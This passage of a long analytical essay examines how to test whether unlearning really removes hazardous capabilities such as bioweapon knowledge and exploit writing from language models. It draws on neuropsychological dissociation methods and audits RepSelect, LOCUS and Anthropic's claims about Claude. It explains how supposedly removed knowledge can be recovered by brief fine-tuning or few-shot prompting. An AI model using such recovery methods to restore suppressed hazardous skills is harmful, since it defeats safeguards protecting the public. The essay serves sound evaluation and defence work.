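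Which result matters depends on the claim. A researcher testing whether certain heads do arithmetic should ask for an immediate answer with no tools, while a developer testing whether a model can still help an attacker should allow long reasoning and every tool the attacker would have. Researchers should run both tests on the comparison ability too, because an edited model may solve as many programming problems as before but need three times as much reasoning. A score that ignores the length of the reasoning would not show that damage.

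*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a more extreme workaround, in which a damaged 27-billion-parameter model with access to code tools found and repaired the faulty part of its own parameters. Smaller models failed. In the damaged part, random numbers had replaced eight rows and were about 200 times as large overall as the originals. The model shrank them to about 10 times the original size, but none of the 139,264 numbers returned to its original value. The repair seems to have worked by reducing interference, without recovering what the rows had contained. This is weak evidence that a model could rebuild deleted knowledge, but it shows that a deficit can come largely from the replacement values.

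### Testing again after unrelated training

The finches recovered because HVC had time to adjust. A researcher could give a network a similar chance by keeping the ablated parts disabled and briefly training the rest on text unrelated to the target capability, then repeat the tests. The reason for doing this is an analogy with the animal experiments, and a network adjusts through training differently from a brain. But the results could distinguish between explanations that an immediate test cannot.

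Suppose an ablation lowers a model's hacking score from 60 to 27 and its programming score from 65 to 45. After training on history and cookery, programming returns to 63 and hacking stays at 28. The loss of programming was probably a disturbance, which would make the lesion more selective than it first looked. If hacking returned to 58 instead, the model must also have had the hacking knowledge outside the disabled parts. The rest of the network may have recovered from a disturbance or learned to make better use of a backup. A joint lesion could help distinguish between these explanations.

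The training text has to exclude the target and anything close to it, or the model may simply relearn the ability. Whether the capability returns after training on the target itself is a separate question about removal. The researcher should also give the same training to the intact model, in case training alone changes the scores, and to a model with random lesions. If a few hundred training steps on cooking text restore any damaged model's hacking score, the recovery is weak evidence about the parts that the researcher chose.

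Unlearned models also need the second test, even though training has already changed their parameters. An edit that pushes activations far from their usual values may disturb neighbouring abilities. Unrelated training could reduce that disturbance, but it could also undo the edit. Reporting only the later scores might therefore overstate how well programming survived, and reporting only the immediate scores might overstate how much hacking knowledge was lost. Both sets of scores should come from the same versions of the model, with the same questions and limits on reasoning and tools.

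## Is the capability gone or only blocked?

Even a perfect double dissociation between hacking and biology can't show whether the edits erased the knowledge or only blocked it, because test scores measure only what a model can do when it is tested. The difference appears when somebody rewords the questions or trains the model a little further.

### Lost knowledge and lost access

A patient who cannot say what a camel is may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it but be unable to reach it. *Category Specific Semantic Impairments* (Warrington and Shallice, 1984) describes signs of lost knowledge that the same two researchers first proposed in 1979. The patient fails on the same items each time, loses specific facts before general ones (and may still know that a camel is an animal), and has much more trouble with rare words than common ones. If the patient still has the knowledge but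 cannot reach it, success should vary more from one attempt to the next, and priming, such as hearing a related word first, should help.

One of their patients, JBR, was a student recovering from a brain infection. He tried to identify 40 drawings twice on the same day and got 68 percent right each time, missing 13. If the failures had been random, he would have missed about 4 drawings both times. The reported consistency (a coefficient of 0.61, where the maximum is 0.71) implies that he missed about 11 both times.

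The patient's success with a drawing did not reliably predict whether he could define the same object's name when he heard it. Warrington and Shallice concluded that he had separate visual and verbal stores of knowledge, and that both were damaged. A psychologist who tested him only with drawings would have wrongly thought he had lost some concepts that he could still explain.

Later research, reviewed by Rogers, Patterson and colleagues (2015) in *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, found a similar contrast between semantic dementia, a disease that gradually erodes knowledge, and semantic aphasia, which follows a stroke. People with semantic dementia tend to fail on the same concepts in different tests, and hints help them little. People with semantic aphasia are less consistent and benefit more from hints. Rogers and colleagues attribute the difficulties in semantic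 aphasia to damage in the systems that control how a person uses knowledge.

Not every patient fits one of these descriptions. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* describes three patients who had lost some items altogether. Even on items they still knew, they did much worse when a photograph appeared for 20 milliseconds instead of 300. According to *Varieties of semantic ‘access’ deficit in Wernicke’s aphasia and semantic aphasia*, repeating an item can help people with Wernicke's aphasia at first and then hinder them, because it also activates competing words.

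The psychologists Brenda Rapp and Alfonso Caramazza found the evidence for the distinction between lost knowledge and blocked access far from compelling. They also argued that nobody can apply criteria for telling the two apart without a theory of how the mind stores and retrieves knowledge. For example, a faint memory might come to mind one day and not the next, which would look like an access problem. A permanently broken route to an intact memory would fail every time, which would look like lost knowledge.

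This objection is even stronger for language models. A model that always gives its most probable answer will answer the same question identically every time, so its consistency doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or only blocked. Researchers need to test for the same knowledge in different ways. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* does this with questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as asking which continent a person's country is in without naming the country.

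After Qwen3-14B unlearned some facts with the method PALU, its accuracy fell by 80.4 percent on direct questions but rose by 0.9 percent on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. Some of the reasoning questions may be easy to guess, which would hide a loss. But a test with only direct questions would have made the facts look mostly gone.

### Recognition without awareness

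People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise familiar faces, often because of brain damage. Some still sweat slightly more in response to familiar faces than to strangers' faces. Some also learn to match a face with its real name faster than with a false one, even though they cannot say whose face it is. Psychologists call this covert recognition.

The false names are a useful control. The same patient learns both kinds of pair, so a good or bad memory for names in general cannot explain the advantage of the real ones. Researchers can similarly look for covert knowledge in an edited model by examining its wrong answers, its activations and how fast it relearns.

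### Scores that are too low

A model can reliably avoid the right answers only if it contains some information about them. A score of 20 percent on WMDP-Cyber would be about five standard deviations below chance, which is very unlikely to be bad luck. The scores of about 23.5 percent on this test in *Cascade* are well within the range expected from guessing.

A score below chance can also have innocent explanations. A model may always choose the letter A on a test where A is rarely right, which researchers can check by reordering the options. Or the wrong options may be common misconceptions that attract anyone who doesn't know the subject. In that case, a reference model should score below chance too.

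Questions without answer options, such as those GUARD-IT answered about news articles, have no obvious chance level, so researchers need a reference model to tell when a score is too low.

TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, compares how much probability the edited and retrained models give to the right answer relative to wrong ones. It tests whether the two sets of ratios could have come from the same distribution, so an edit can fail by making the right answers too improbable or by leaving them too probable. Yoon and colleagues note that several later studies used TOFU without the retrained model and counted any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting.

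A score at chance doesn't show that the knowledge is gone either, because a method like SCALPEL can aim directly at that score.

### What the activations still contain

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. Suppose an edited model gets 25 percent of questions right, but a probe can pick the right answer from its activations 60 percent of the time. The activations then still contain relevant information that the model doesn't use in its answers.

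The result depends on where researchers put the probe. If an edit changes only the later layers, a probe there might find nothing even though the earlier layers produce exactly the same activations as before.

A probe can also learn the subject from its own training examples. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) raises this problem for image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes such as cats and trucks. Most of the network turns a picture into a list of features, and a final layer uses the features to choose a class. The researchers took networks that had unlearned one class, kept the features fixed and retrained only the final layer. They used artificial points instead of real pictures, so the network could not learn what the missing class looked like from the test itself.

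These are the average results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes:

| Version | Accuracy on the removed class | Accuracy after the recovery test |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 32.7% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Negative Gradient+ | 0.0% | 23.1% |

All four unlearning methods looked about equally successful before the test. Bad Teacher and DELETE had evidently left the features of the removed class almost intact. SCRUB recovered to 33 percent, but the network that had never seen the class did just as well, so SCRUB's recovery need not reflect hidden knowledge. Features that distinguish nine kinds of picture apparently help somewhat in recognising a tenth.

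A probe for a language model needs the same comparison. If it finds the right answer 60 percent of the time in the edited model and 58 percent in a reference model, it is mostly detecting general knowledge that helps with the questions. The comparison also makes it less important whether the edited model uses the information, because any large excess over the reference must come from training on the target material.

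### Relearning in damaged networks

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) showed that a network can retain knowledge that it seems to have lost. They trained a small network on 100 random pairs of inputs and outputs until it had learned them perfectly. Training it on 5 new pairs then made it worse at the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the original pairs, its performance on the other 50 at first improved almost as much. The result was similar when they retrained it on only 10 pairs and tested it on the other 90.

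The pairs were random, so practising some could not have taught the network the others. The information must still have been in its weights. Each pair depended on many weights, and the new training had disturbed the weights for all the pairs at once. Relearning a few pairs pushed those weights back towards their old values.

A simplified version of their analysis uses a network with one output, which is a weighted sum of the inputs. It has learned the right outputs for two inputs, a and b, before random noise g changes its weights. The errors are now g·a and g·b. A small training step on a changes the weights by −η(g·a)a, where η sets the size of the step. Half the squared error on b then changes by about

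−η(g·a)(g·b)(a·b)

If the noise in each weight is independent with variance σ², the average change is

−ησ²(a·b)²

Training on a reduces the error on b on average, unless the two inputs are at right angles, in which case the average error doesn't change. *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) measures this effect by recording the error on one set of associations before and after the network relearns a different set.

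Something similar can happen in people. *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Plaut, 1992) describes EE, a postal worker who had trouble understanding written words after a head injury. He practised 12 of 24 words containing "ough", such as "bough", with pictures as reminders. His score rose from 4 to 12 on the practised words and from 1 to 7 on the others. Knowing what "bough" means doesn't help with the meaning of "cough", so it seems EE had not entirely lost the unpractised words.

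### Why relearning needs a reference model

A model can also regain its score simply because the subject is easy to learn. The invented figures below show the percentage of correct answers as two models train on the same material. The last two columns show two possible results for the reference model.

| Training steps | Edited model | Reference, if the subject is easy | Reference, if the subject is hard |
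|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 50 | 45 | 45 | 28 |
| 100 | 55 | 54 | 31 |
| 400 | 60 | 60 | 45 |

The edited model's learning curve looks like rapid recovery, but it is no evidence of retained knowledge if the subject is easy, because a model that never knew the subject learns it just as fast. If the subject is hard, the edited model has a large head start over that model, probably from its earlier training.

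Psychologists have measured memory in this way since the 1880s, when Hermann Ebbinghaus compared the time needed to learn a list with the time needed to relearn it. For a model, the saving is

1 − n_edited / n_reference

where n is the number of steps a model takes to reach a chosen score. For a score of 45 percent, the saving is zero if the subject is easy and 1 − 50/400, or 87.5 percent, if it is hard. With the weakly filtered model as the reference, Shilov and colleagues' results give a saving of about 85 percent for RMU and about −8 percent for SGTM.

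Training a reference version of a large language model is extremely expensive. A cheaper alternative, following Hinton and Plaut's design, is to train the edited model on some facts and test it on others. If the facts are unrelated and the model really lacks the knowledge, training on the first set should teach it how to answer such questions, but not the facts in the second set. Results with related facts are harder to interpret because learning some virology makes other virology easier to work out.

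Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied this idea to language models in 2024, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* According to *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), theirs was one of two studies that restored most unlearned models by briefly training them further on independent or even harmless material from the same field. Much of what those models had seemed to forget was therefore still in their parameters.

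Deeb and Roger's work also suggests that unlearning may look more durable when researchers first add the target knowledge in a separate round of training. TOFU and MUSE both add knowledge this way, so Sondej and colleagues avoid them. But the makers of these benchmarks controlled which knowledge they added, so they could also provide reference models trained without it. Knowledge from a model's original training is a more realistic target, but researchers can seldom retrain the model without it.

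### RepSelect

Sondej and colleagues think most unlearning is easy to reverse because it changes the same directions in a network as relearning does. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found the 50 directions along which activations varied most for texts on hazardous biology. These directions also accounted for 36.4 percent of the variation for harmless texts, so they mostly represent general language and biology. They contained 34 percent of the change measured in simulated relearning, and 33 to 41 percent of the change measured for older unlearning methods.

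Their method, RepSelect, weakens the edit along such directions. In its simplest form, it replaces each activation a used to calculate the edit with

a′ = a − Σ (1 − λ_min/λ_i)⟨a, v_i⟩v_i

Here the v_i are the strongest directions (512 by default), λ_i is the strength of each, and λ_min is the strength of the weakest of them. The part of the activation along v_i shrinks to λ_min/λ_i of its original size. For example, if a direction is 20 times as strong as the weakest, 5 percent of that part remains. With RepSelect, about 6 percent of the edit was in the top 50 directions.

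The researchers tested RepSelect and five older unlearning methods on three models and five targets, which included hazardous knowledge and tendencies such as flattery. After unlearning, they trained each model for ten passes on related material that didn't include the test items, and recorded the highest average probability it gave to each token of the target answers. In all 15 combinations of model and target, RepSelect left this probability further below the original model's level than any older method did. The drop was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best older method, with a median of 10.

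These are some of the probabilities for models edited with RepSelect:

| Model and target | Before relearning | Highest during relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hazardous biology | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, hazardous biology | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answers condoning animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, answers condoning animal abuse | 0.090 | 0.183 |

The biology results are impressive because the probabilities stayed very low. The tendency to condone animal abuse came back much more, and in Qwen its probability doubled. Sondej and colleagues note that even a 13 percent reduction per token compounds to a factor of about 0.001 (0.87⁵⁰) over a 50-token answer. But that is the relative probability of one exact answer, and the model could say much the same thing in other words.

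The ratio of 4 to 40 also combines two results. Every method had to stop once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a fixed amount. By then, two of the best older methods, NPO and RMU, had barely reduced Llama's hazardous biology knowledge, so there was little for relearning to restore. On animal abuse, the older methods did as well as RepSelect at first, but relearning then reversed their effect. Only the second result is evidence that RepSelect's edits last longer.

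The researchers also chose each method's settings to give the lowest score after relearning, so the relearning test partly measures what they had optimised. They chose settings separately for a second test, which put five examples in the prompt. The model that resists relearning may therefore not be the same model that resists the five-example prompt.

On this second test, the unmodified Llama got 51.7 percent of the biology questions right and the RepSelect version got 0.1 percent. A model that had lost the knowledge but still tried to choose among the four options would probably score about 25 percent, so the RepSelect version might no longer be answering in the expected form. A model retrained without the material would have shown what score to expect, but the study compares RepSelect only with the original model and other edits. The study gives good evidence of durable suppression, but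 weaker evidence that the edited model is close to one that never learned the material.

### What does slow recovery prove?

If an edited model relearns much faster than a good reference model, it has probably kept some of the knowledge. Slow relearning is harder to interpret, because the edit may have made the model worse at learning in general or disturbed the features any model would use to learn the subject.

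Negative Gradient+ probably damaged the image classifiers. Its networks recovered to only 23.1 percent on the removed class, compared with 32.7 percent for networks that had never seen it. The method also lowered accuracy on the other nine classes from 94.7 to 88.6 percent. In one case that Dehghani and colleagues examined closely, pictures of the removed class had scattered among the features of several other classes. A score below that of networks that never saw the class therefore looks more like damage than unusually thorough forgetting.

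The speed of recovery also depends on where the damage is. Plaut damaged a network that mapped 40 written words to their meanings, choosing lesions that each left it reading only about 20 percent of the words correctly. Plaut then retrained the network on half the words and tested whether it also improved on the other half.

| Connections removed | Retraining needed to pass 90% on practised words | Unpractised words |
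|---|---|---|
| 50% of those that refine meanings | Under 20 passes | Rose from 20% to 68% |
| 30% of those nearest the spelling | Over 40 passes | No improvement |

The network recovered more slowly from the lesion that removed the smaller share of connections. Plaut attributes this to the different functions of the two sets of connections. Words with similar meanings need similar refinement, so practising one helps with others, but words with similar spellings usually have unrelated meanings, and the network has to relearn them one at a time. Slow recovery in a language model might likewise reflect which part the edit changed rather than how much knowledge it removed.

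Some unlearning methods are designed to edit the model so that it relearns the capability slowly. This may be all a developer wants, since slow recovery makes misuse harder, whatever causes it. But if the model has become hard to train on anything, people who want to adapt it for harmless work will face the same difficulty.

A developer can check for a general learning problem by training the edited and original models on an unrelated new subject, such as gardening. If the edited model learns gardening as fast as the original but relearns hacking slowly, such a problem is unlikely. RepSelect kept MMLU accuracy within 1 to 2 percent of the original, which shows that the models retained their knowledge but not that they could still learn normally.

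The false names used in prosopagnosia research suggest another control. Researchers could teach the edited model some harmless facts it had unlearned, along with invented facts of the same form and difficulty. A general learning problem would slow both, so if the model learned the real facts much faster, that would suggest that traces of them remained. Real facts may also fit better with the model's other knowledge, so a small difference in speed would be weak evidence without a reference model for comparison.

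Finally, a model may resist one recovery test and fail another. Dehghani and colleagues also ran an older test that uses five real pictures of the removed class. On TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, the average accuracies on the removed class were:

| Recovery test | Retrained reference | Bad Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 39.4% | 44.2% |
| Five real pictures | 4.2% | 86.2% |

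With artificial points, Bad Teacher's networks show almost as little trace of the class as the reference networks do. With five real pictures, they recover most of the class, while the reference networks recover very little. A developer who ran only the first test could easily have concluded that the class was gone.

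## What should a complete test contain?

Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot write exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) but can still repair the flaws. The two skills are close neighbours, because both require reading code and noticing what is wrong with it. A good test needs at least four altered copies of the model. One copy gets an edit against writing exploits, another an edit against repairing flaws, and a third a sham edit against gardening. The developer weakens the fourth with random noise. Every copy then takes the same four tests, each with 2,000 four-option questions. These scores are invented:

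| Version | Exploits | Repairs | Gardening | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 60 | 62 | 64 | 65 |
| Exploit edit | 30 | 60.5 | 63.5 | 64.5 |
| Repair edit | 57 | 33 | 63.5 | 64 |
| Gardening edit (sham) | 59 | 61 | 35 | 64.5 |
| Random noise | 45 | 47 | 49 | 50 |

Each rival explanation of the low exploit score predicts something about a different part of this table.

| Rival explanation | Scores that count against it |
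|---|---|
| The model can no longer read questions or pick letters | The exploit edit left general knowledge at 64.5 |
| The edit weakened the whole model | The exploit edit scored below the noisy copy on exploits (30 and 45) and above it on repairs (60.5 and 47) |
| Any edit of this type destroys exploit writing | The sham removed gardening (35) but left exploits at 59 |
| Any edit involving security code destroys exploit writing | The repair edit left exploits at 57 |
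| Both skills use one resource, in different amounts | The exploit and repair edits cross over: 30 and 57 on exploits, 60.5 and 33 on repairs |

The developer should also repeat each edit at several strengths. Suppose doubling the strength of the exploit edit lowers the exploit score to 26 and the repair score to 51. If the gardening score has also dropped to about 50, the stronger edit is probably damaging the whole model. If the gardening score is still 63, the edit is probably damaging something that exploits and repairs both depend on, and the original strength may already have been close to doing so.

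### How small must a loss be?

The exploit edit lowered the repair score by 1.5 points. A small test can easily miss a large loss, yet researchers often call an ability spared if the drop is not statistically significant.

Both models answer the same questions, so the useful information is in the answers that changed. Let b be the number of questions that only the intact model got right, c the number that only the edited model got right, and n the total. The drop is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

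SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here are two invented results:

| | Small test | Large test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 2,000 |
| Only the intact model right | 8 | 90 |
| Only the edited model right | 3 | 60 |
| Drop, in points | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Standard error | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| 90% interval for the true drop | −0.4 to 10.4 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

The large test gives much better evidence that the skill survived, even though its 1.5-point drop is significant at the usual 5 percent level and the small test's 5-point drop is not. Based on the large test, the true loss is probably no more than 2.5 points, while the small test's result is compatible with a loss of 10 points.

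An equivalence margin is the largest loss at which the developer will still call a capability "spared". If the margin is 3 points, the developer can make that claim only when the upper end of the 90 percent confidence interval for the loss is below 3. A model whose true loss is exactly 3 points then has about a 5 percent chance of passing.

The right margin depends on who will use the model, so it can't be derived from statistics. Three points, for example, is about 8 percent of the intact model's 37-point lead over guessing, which may be acceptable to a hobbyist but not to a hospital. The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because almost any result would pass with some margin. A claim of removal also needs a margin, because the edited model and a reference model can differ a lot even when a short test finds no significant difference.

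### What replaces the control group?

Psychologists usually compare a patient's scores with those of healthy people. *The R package singcar*, a guide to software for such comparisons, defines a deficit as an abnormally low score compared with the control group, and a dissociation as an abnormally large difference between two scores.

The older convention was the classical pattern, in which a patient is normal on one task and impaired on the other. Noise near the cutoff can easily produce this pattern. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single-case studies* reports simulations in which members of the control group often met this criterion for a dissociation.

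The psychologists John Crawford and Paul Garthwaite proposed in 2005 that the difference between the scores should itself be unusual among controls. To compare tasks with different scales, they express each score as z, the number of standard deviations from the control group's average. The size of the discrepancy is then

z_diff = (z_A − z_B) / √(2 − 2r)

where r is the correlation between the two tasks in the control group. Their *Revised Standardised Difference Test* also estimates what proportion of the control population would show a more extreme discrepancy.

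A complete test should use a set of sham edits on different subjects as its control group. Comparing the real edit with these shows whether it separates the two skills more than edits of this type usually do. Unedited copies of the language model would be useless as controls because they give identical answers. Their standard deviation is zero, so the slightest change would count as infinitely unusual.

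For example, suppose that 20 shams lower exploits and repairs by 2 points each on average, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. A weak version of the exploit edit lowers exploits by 6 points and repairs by 3, so the drops are 2 and 0.5 standard deviations larger than the sham average. If the correlation between the two drops among shams is 0.84, z_diff is 2.65, which would be rare. If the correlation is 0.35, z_diff is only 1.32, which would be fairly common. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how closely the two scores usually move together.

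Those two correlations come from *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003), which studied patients at a hospital in Rome. Among 157 patients with suspected language problems, the ability to name objects had a correlation of 0.84 with the ability to name actions. If the two had been unrelated, about 79 patients should have scored above average on one and below average on the other, but only 20 did. A normal distribution with a correlation of 0.84 would give about 29, so there was no sign that dissociations were unusually common among these patients.

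Bates and colleagues also point out that unreliable tests have low correlations, which makes apparent dissociations more common. Two 100-question tests will often seem to dissociate for this reason alone. If two scores normally move together, a person near the average on both can be more unusual than a person who is very low on both. An edit that lowers the exploit score by 6 points and leaves the repair score unchanged may therefore be more informative than one that lowers them by 25 and 20 points.

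If the shams barely affect either skill, they are a weak reference group for the same reason as healthy controls who score near the ceiling. The developer therefore also needs noisy copies with large losses to compare with a badly damaged model.

### Questions, seeds and selection

An edit usually involves some randomness, such as the order of the training texts, which researchers control with a number called a seed. Repeating the edit with another seed gives a different model. If a developer's claim concerns only the model it will release, a large set of questions may be enough. A claim about the method needs several seeds, however many questions there are. Suppose three seeds lower the repair score by 0, 1.5 and 3 points. The average is still 1.5, but a 90 percent interval based on the variation between seeds runs from −1 to 4, and its upper end exceeds the 3-point margin.

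Five seeds tested on the same 2,000 questions are not equivalent to 10,000 questions, because a set of questions that happens to be easy will be easy for all five models. To account for this, the researcher can draw both seeds and questions at random, with replacement, recalculate the drop, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much it varies. Questions based on the same passage should stay together, since a model that misreads the passage may fail all of them. The method works poorly with only three seeds.

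Whether a test needs a correction for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. If a researcher looks for losses in 20 unharmed subjects, using independent tests and a 5 percent threshold, there is a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A standard correction, such as Holm's, keeps that chance to at most 5 percent by requiring stronger evidence. A claim that all 20 subjects were spared doesn't need the correction, because every subject has to pass. Neither does a claim of a crossover, which requires a clear difference on both tests. But if a developer checks 20 subjects and reports only the 12 that passed, the risk of error is no longer 5 percent.

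Researchers also need to test a lesion on different questions from the ones they used to choose it and its settings, such as the strength of the edit, the layer and the number of training steps. In practice, they need three sets of questions: one for finding the parts to change, one for choosing the settings, and one that nobody uses until the end. If they adjust the edit after a disappointing final result, the last set has become part of the search and they need a new one.

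### Matching the evidence to the claim

The matrix of edits and tests mostly concerns selective loss. The other two claims need evidence of other kinds.

| Claim | Evidence required | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Selective loss | A large loss on new target questions; close neighbours spared within a stated margin; a crossover with weakened copies; sham edits that spare the target | A stable average on a broad test |
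| Removal | Scores, activations and relearning speed close to those of a reference model, within stated margins; several kinds of recovery test | A score at chance |
| Separable machinery | Edits in both directions by the same method; a crossover at several strengths; joint lesions that rule out a backup for one skill; evidence of what the edited parts do | Opposite losses that a gate could produce |

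A result can satisfy a lower row without satisfying a higher one. A model retrained without any biology texts has had its biology knowledge removed by definition, but it may also have become worse at medicine. If no reference model exists, as is usual for large language models, a developer can still report which recovery tests failed to restore the capability, which is a useful claim but a weaker one than removal.

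### An audit of LOCUS

LOCUS, the method Akash Das and Ishan Roy present in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, comes closer to this design than most. They pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic. They swap activations between the two, one component at a time, and select the components where the swap most affects the model's preference for the right answer. They then find the directions that distinguish hazardous questions from harmless ones, subtract any overlap with directions important for general use, and remove what remains from the inputs to the selected components. Finally, they run 100 steps of training to make the model forget, changing only about 1 percent of the parameters in those components.

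The main result for Qwen3-8B is a fall in average WMDP accuracy from 62.1 to 38.9 percent, with 95.8 percent of general performance retained. No single model had that average. Das and Roy made three models, one for each hazardous subject, and averaged each model's score on its own target. Davies recounts a similar complaint by the psychologist Alfonso Caramazza, who argued that averaging patients with different damage "results in meaningless entities". The separate scores, from an appendix, are much more informative:

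| Target of the edit | Biology | Cyber | Chemistry | General performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 61.7 | 59.9 | 100 |
| Biology | 37.8 | 61.2 | 59.3 | 96.2 |
| Cyber | 64.1 | 39.9 | 59.1 | 95.9 |
| Chemistry | 64.3 | 61.0 | 38.9 | 96.1 |

These results form three double dissociations. After the biology edit, the model scored 26.3 points lower on biology than after the cyber edit, and 21.3 points higher on cyber. The other two pairs of edits show the same crossover, and the pattern also held in Gemma-3-4B-IT and Phi-4-mini-instruct. Each edit also serves as a sham control for the other two subjects, so it is hard to argue that hazardous knowledge fails under any edit of this type. A single shared resource cannot explain the results either.

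Das and Roy handled the data carefully. They used 20 percent of the questions to find components, 30 percent to find directions, 30 percent for training and the last 20 percent for testing. They fixed the settings before using the test questions.

They also compared their chosen components with random sets of the same size. The test counts how many of R random sets did at least as well:

p = (1 + number of random sets that matched or beat the real one) / (R + 1)

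With 19 random sets, p can't go below 0.05, so a convincing result needs many more. When the edits involved few components, the chosen ones generally lowered WMDP scores much more than random ones. That comparison measured only forgetting, so it doesn't show which choice was more selective. A separate experiment gives some evidence about selectivity, because the balance between forgetting and general performance became much worse when Das and Roy replaced the chosen components with a non-specific set.

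The most important missing test is one of harmless knowledge closely related to the hazardous knowledge. Das and Roy wrote harmless questions to match the hazardous ones but used them only to build the edits. The biology edit may have removed a lot of ordinary biology along with the dangerous kind, and neither the cyber test nor the five general benchmarks would necessarily reveal it. The study also lacks a copy of the model weakened by untargeted noise, though the crossovers between subjects make up for much of that.

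The error bars understate the uncertainty because they cover variation between three seeds but not the choice of questions. WMDP has only 408 chemistry questions, so the test portion contains about 82. With so few questions, a score near 39 percent could easily be off by 10 points. If 8 of the 82 answers changed after the biology edit, the 90 percent interval for the chemistry loss would extend almost 6 points either side of the reported 0.6, which is too wide to show that the loss is within a 3-point margin. The crossovers are large enough to be convincing despite this uncertainty, but the results don't establish that the edit spared chemistry almost perfectly.

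Some of the reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. On an 82-question test, each question is worth 1.2 points, so the scores from three runs must either be identical or have a standard deviation of at least 0.57. The paper reports 0.4 for the original model on chemistry. Averaging over several wordings of each question could explain this, but the description of the main test mentions only one wording. The paper also reports that general performance under gradient ascent was 87.4 percent of the original, but the model kept between 57 and 86 percent on the five benchmarks, and an average cannot be higher than all its parts. By the paper's formula, the score should be about 79 percent. This mistake makes a competing method look better, so it doesn't explain LOCUS's advantage, but it is a reason to wait for the code and a replication before relying on small differences.

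LOCUS does not support a claim of removal. On biology, the edited Qwen model still scored 12.8 points above chance, about a third of its original margin. Das and Roy then trained it on 100 biology questions using LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added parameters. After 100 steps it scored 58.4 percent, recovering about three quarters of the loss. The model edited with gradient ascent recovered almost all of its loss, so relearning was slower with LOCUS. Without a reference model, nobody can tell how much of the recovery was new learning.

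In the layers that LOCUS changed most, a probe of the model's activations found the right answer only 31.5 percent of the time, compared with 67 or 68 percent after older methods. This lower accuracy suggests more complete removal, but the edited model itself answered 37.8 percent correctly, so it must have been using information that the probe missed.

The evidence for separable machinery is mixed. Das and Roy measured how much the directions for two hazardous subjects overlap in Qwen, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). They found values of 0.08 to 0.09, which they interpret as substantial separation. But two random sets of 16 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by only 16/4,096 on average, or about 0.004, which is less than a twentieth of the observed overlap. Random directions may be too strict a comparison, because activations don't fill the space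 evenly, but the measured overlap alone isn't evidence that the subjects have little in common. When Das and Roy repeated the search for important components, they found some agreement between different subjects and concluded that the components don't divide cleanly into three circuits.

These results therefore support, at most, a claim about performance. In three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, each edit greatly lowered accuracy on its own hazardous subject and lowered it much less on the other two. The capability also returned more slowly than after the older edits. Das and Roy similarly describe "increased resistance to recovery" rather than permanent deletion.

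### What developers have reported about Claude

Commercial developers have published much less evidence of this kind. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote that the model had weaker cyber capabilities than Claude Mythos Preview and that it had tried to reduce them during training. But Mythos Preview is more capable in general, so it would probably be better at hacking anyway. The announcement gives no scores for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without those efforts, which would be the natural control.

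A comparison with the previous model, Opus 4.6, is more suggestive. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 made notable gains in advanced software engineering, but the blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, summarised its cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6. If hacking normally improves along with programming, something may have held the model's hacking ability back. Anthropic could check this by plotting cyber scores against programming scores for its earlier models and seeing whether Opus 4.7 falls well below the curve. But the two models differ in much more than one intervention, so comparing Opus 4.7 with a copy that didn't receive the intervention would be far better.

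Any claim that training reduced a capability needs results with safeguards off, because safeguards can hide a change in capability. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, that model was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber evaluations without safeguards, and about equal to it with safeguards.

SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5 was nearly as good as Claude Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but well behind at turning them into working exploits. Anthropic says this gap is deliberate, because it avoided training the model directly on offensive tasks. That may be right, but this is a single dissociation, and writing a working exploit may be harder than finding the flaw. It would help to check whether models that find flaws equally well, but were trained without this restriction, write better exploits. Even if they do, Anthropic is describing a skill it chose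 not to teach, which is different from one it taught and then removed.

### Does a safety claim need the reverse edit?

A developer could reasonably object to building a model that writes exploits but cannot repair flaws, because customers want the opposite and the product's safety depends on what the product can do. If the ability to write exploits is unusually fragile, that helps the developer, since it will be easier to remove.

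For a claim of selective loss, this objection is mostly right, provided the developer has the noisy copies and sham edits. Teuber asked which part of the brain a function depended on, and a developer who makes no claim about the model's internal organisation doesn't have to answer the equivalent question about the model.

The reverse edit, which targets repair, still has two advantages over an unrelated sham. It can show whether any disturbance to security code would have abolished exploit writing, which a gardening edit cannot do because gardening texts contain no code. It also checks that the repair test can detect a loss. If the repair score stayed at 60 whatever anyone did to the model, a score of 60.5 after the exploit edit would be weak evidence that repair had survived. A developer could get much the same information from a sham aimed at harmless code and a set of noisy copies, without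 producing a model that can attack software but not defend it.

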